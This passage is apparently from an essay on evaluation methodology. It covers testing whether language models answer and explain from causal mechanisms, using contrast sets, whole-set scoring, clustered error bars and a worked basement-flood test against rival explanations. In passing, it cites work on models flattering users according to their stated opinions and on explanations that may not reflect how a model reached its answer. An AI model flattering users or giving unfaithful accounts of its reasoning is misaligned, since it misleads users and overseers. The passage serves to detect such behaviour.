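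*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how convincing a result can look without a proper comparison. The experiments gave small models a hint naming a wrong option and tested whether their later explanations drew on the hint. In one model, a pattern in the activations very accurately indicated which option the hint had named. Editing that pattern shifted the model's word probabilities at the start of its explanation more than a random edit of similar form did. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and repeated the procedure, editing the resulting pattern, which contained no information about the hint, produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the apparent evidence came from the procedure. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint was "not established", since the explanation might draw on it by some other route.

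### Scoring the whole set

Suppose two models each average 75% on sets of four variations. One always misses the question about the pit, while the other answers every question correctly for three-quarters of the stories and none correctly for the rest. If passing a set requires answering all four questions correctly, the first model never passes and the second passes 75% of the time. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about flattery. Each reply may look reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when you compare replies to users with different opinions.

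Scoring whole sets also widens the gap between the mechanism user and the narrator. They average 90% and 50% on individual items, but if their errors are independent, they pass 0.9⁴ = 66% and 0.5⁴ = 6% of sets of four.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) popularised this kind of scoring. Experts made small changes to existing test questions, usually so that the right answer changed. A model passed a set only if it answered the original question and all its changed versions correctly. The table gives percentage scores for three of the ten tests. The last column shows roughly what the whole-set score would have been if errors had been independent.

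| Test | Changed versions per set | Original questions | Changed questions | Whole sets | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 17 |
| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 27 |
| IMDb (positive or negative film reviews) | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79 |

On BoolQ, the model tended to answer every question about a passage correctly or miss several, so five correct answers were much weaker evidence than five independent ones. On the other two tests, errors were close to independent.

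Whole-set scores can also fall below the level expected from independent errors. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 43.4% of single questions correctly but only 2.7% of pairs, compared with an expected figure of about 19%. This happens if a model usually gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, because the correct answers differ. *The Flip Test* (2026) reports direct observations of this in video-generating models. The two starting pictures in each pair should lead to opposite outcomes, but the models showed the same outcome for 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated ones.

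Pairs are especially useful when the outcome depends on a hidden property. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether objects in a video will touch, tested on pairs of scenes with the same starting positions but different physical properties. The system got 59.6% of the scenes right but only 27.1% of the pairs, about four points above random guessing. GPT-5.5 got 22.4% of the pairs right, slightly below random guessing.

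Other recent models do much better on pairs of text problems. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) pairs solvable mechanics problems with flawed ones that a model should reject. In one group of 20 pairs, the published scores imply that Claude Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 both solved every valid problem, but Opus 5 accepted 19 of the flawed ones and Opus 5.5 accepted none. GPT-6-Luna accepted at most four flawed problems, but it solved only two valid ones, so its rejections are poor evidence that it recognised the flaws. In a similar test, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), five models together handled both problems in a pair correctly in 38 to 40 of 45 cases, depending on the prompt.

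Gardner and colleagues warn that their contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a model draws the line between answers in the wrong place, but a pass can't confirm that it draws the line correctly everywhere, because nobody can test every nearby case. They are right that a pass isn't proof, but it can still make particular rival explanations less likely, as in the calculation for the narrator.

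### The cost in false failures

A strict rule also fails many models that should pass. The model that uses the mechanism fails 34% of sets of four because it makes at least one error, and it fails longer sets more often. The table compares four rules, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Mechanism user passes | Narrator passes | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 right | 66% | 6% | 10.5 |
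| At least 3 of 4 right | 95% | 31% | 3.0 |
| All 8 right | 43% | 0.4% | 110 |
| At least 7 of 8 right | 81% | 3.5% | 23 |

Allowing one miss in eight variations leads to fewer errors of both kinds than allowing none in four. But a model that always makes one particular mistake, such as leaving out the pit, would still pass if only one variation tests for it. The tester should therefore have at least two variations for each rival or, where a rival has only one, allow no miss on it.

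A compromise is to give partial credit that rises steeply with the number of correct answers. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which tests models with questions about aerial video, squares the fraction of questions in each group that a model answers correctly. Three correct answers out of four therefore score 56%, compared with 75% under proportional scoring and zero under all-or-nothing scoring. The broad ordering of its results was the same under all three methods.

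A model's strict score can also be much lower than its ordinary score mainly because the scoring rule is stricter. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) gave models up to five versions of each published competition problem, with different numbers. One small model, Light-R1-7B-DS, scored 78.6% on the original problems from one competition but got every version right for only 54.9% of them. Yao and colleagues attribute such drops partly to memorised problems. However, the model averaged 75.8% over the new versions, so most of its drop came from the stricter rule. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 96.4% even under that rule.

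*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports both the share of all pairs a model gets right and the share it gets right among pairs whose original question it answered correctly. If a model correctly answers 80 of 100 original questions and the changed versions of 60 of those 80, the figures are 60% and 75%. The second figure avoids counting a model's inability to solve the original problem as a failure to respond to the change.

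An answer key that accepts only one answer can also cause false failures. *TempoBench* (2025) tests whether a model can identify which inputs caused a system's behaviour, and sometimes several answers are equally valid. The paper reports that accepting all of them left scores unchanged in 51 of 76 test conditions, and the largest gain was 2.57 percentage points. The effect was small in this benchmark, but testers would need to run the same check to know whether it is small in theirs.

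### Counting stories instead of questions

Because errors often cluster, a test's margin of error depends on how many different stories it contains as well as how many questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% confidence intervals, which treat every problem as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

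The design effect, a standard formula from survey research, gives the approximate loss of information. If each source supplies m questions, and ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same source:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
              = 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7
100 / 7.7     = 13
```

The 100 problems from ten templates therefore gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. *MisleadQA* (2026) accounts for these groups by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random and recalculating the scores.

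These methods need a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's tests on programming tasks, intervals computed by resampling whole groups contained the true score 53% of the time with two groups and never with one. A hundred questions about one basement story could therefore show a lot about how a model handles that story, but they would give no margin of error for other stories.

Adding stories helps more than asking the same questions again. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty ranges evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

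### A complete check on the flood

For a complete check, the tester writes down the mechanism, its rivals, the variations and the rule for passing before giving any model the story. Otherwise, the tester could keep changing the test until it gives the result they want. In the story, the power was off for the whole storm, and the answer to every question is a number of litres on the floor.

The earlier predictions for the flood covered one change at a time, but combining changes can distinguish between more rival mechanisms. The last column in this table represents a model that answers 0 whenever the story mentions a battery and otherwise repeats the original amount.

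| Change | Power cut stopped the pump | Storm overwhelmed the pump | Pit left out | "Batteries prevent floods" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery that lasts the whole storm | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Pit that holds 300 litres | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Battery that lasts only the first 30 minutes | 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |
| Battery, and rain twice as heavy | 600 | 5,400 | 0 | 0 |
| New wall paint | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

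With the 30-minute battery, for example, the pump keeps the pit empty for half an hour. Another 900 litres then come in, and 300 of them overflow. Each rival account answers only one of the first four questions correctly. But the three that the storm account gets wrong all depend on whether the pump had power, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence against it.

The tester repeats this for about 30 stories with different mechanisms, such as a freezer that thaws or a greenhouse that overheats. Before testing any model, the tester checks that the scoring works. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of reasoning puzzles, discards all its results unless a perfect solver scores 1 and a program that copies the story scores 0. For the flood, the correct equations should pass every set, and each rival's equations should fail.

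The model then answers each question ten times, each in a new conversation, and passes a story if its most common answer is right for all five questions. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would pass about 99% of sets of four discriminating variations, instead of 66% with one answer per question. The real gain will be smaller because some errors recur. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal data analysis, about a third of the reasoning errors occurred in all three runs. Repetition helped even less on He's policy questions.

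To answer, the narrator gets the stories without their quantities, which shows how many sets a model can pass without calculating. To explain, it gets the full story and the tested model's answer, and writes a causal account that fits them. Comparing the narrator with the tested model story by story gives a smaller margin of error than comparing their averages, because the same stories tend to be hard for both.

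A grader then compares both sets of explanations with the known mechanism, without knowing who wrote them. The tester removes the final answers because, as the studies of judges found, a right answer can make faulty reasoning look sound. The remaining reasoning may still reveal the answer, so the grader also has to identify the first false step. The tester includes some deliberately false explanations to check whether the grader can do this.

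Finally, a reader predicts the model's answers to the variations, first using the model's own explanation of the battery question and then using the narrator's. Mayne and colleagues made the same comparison by swapping explanations between models that gave the same answer. The table shows what each result would justify.

| Result | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|
| The model is right about the full battery but passes few whole sets | It can answer the familiar question |
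| Its wrong answers match one rival's column | It answers as if that rival were true |
| Its wrong answers fit no column | Nothing yet about which mechanism it uses |
| It passes many more sets than the narrator | In stories like these, its answers depend on the causes as the mechanism requires |
| The grader finds its explanations correct | It can explain such cases correctly, however it reached its answers |
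| Its explanations predict its answers better than the narrator's do | They contain some information about what led to its answers |
| Swapping the inflow between two runs changes the answer as the equations require, and a matched control swap does not | It uses an internal value for the inflow |

Suppose a model passes 20 of the 30 stories and the narrator passes two. The model's pass rate is 67%, with a 95% margin of roughly 17 points either way, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the grader also finds the model's explanations correct, but they predict its answers no better than the narrator's explanations do, the tester can say that the model bases its answers on the right causes and can describe them, but not that its description reports how it reached those answers. The claim also covers only short stories that state every quantity. For hospital records or server logs,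 where the model has to find the relevant facts first, the tester would need new cases with their own rivals.
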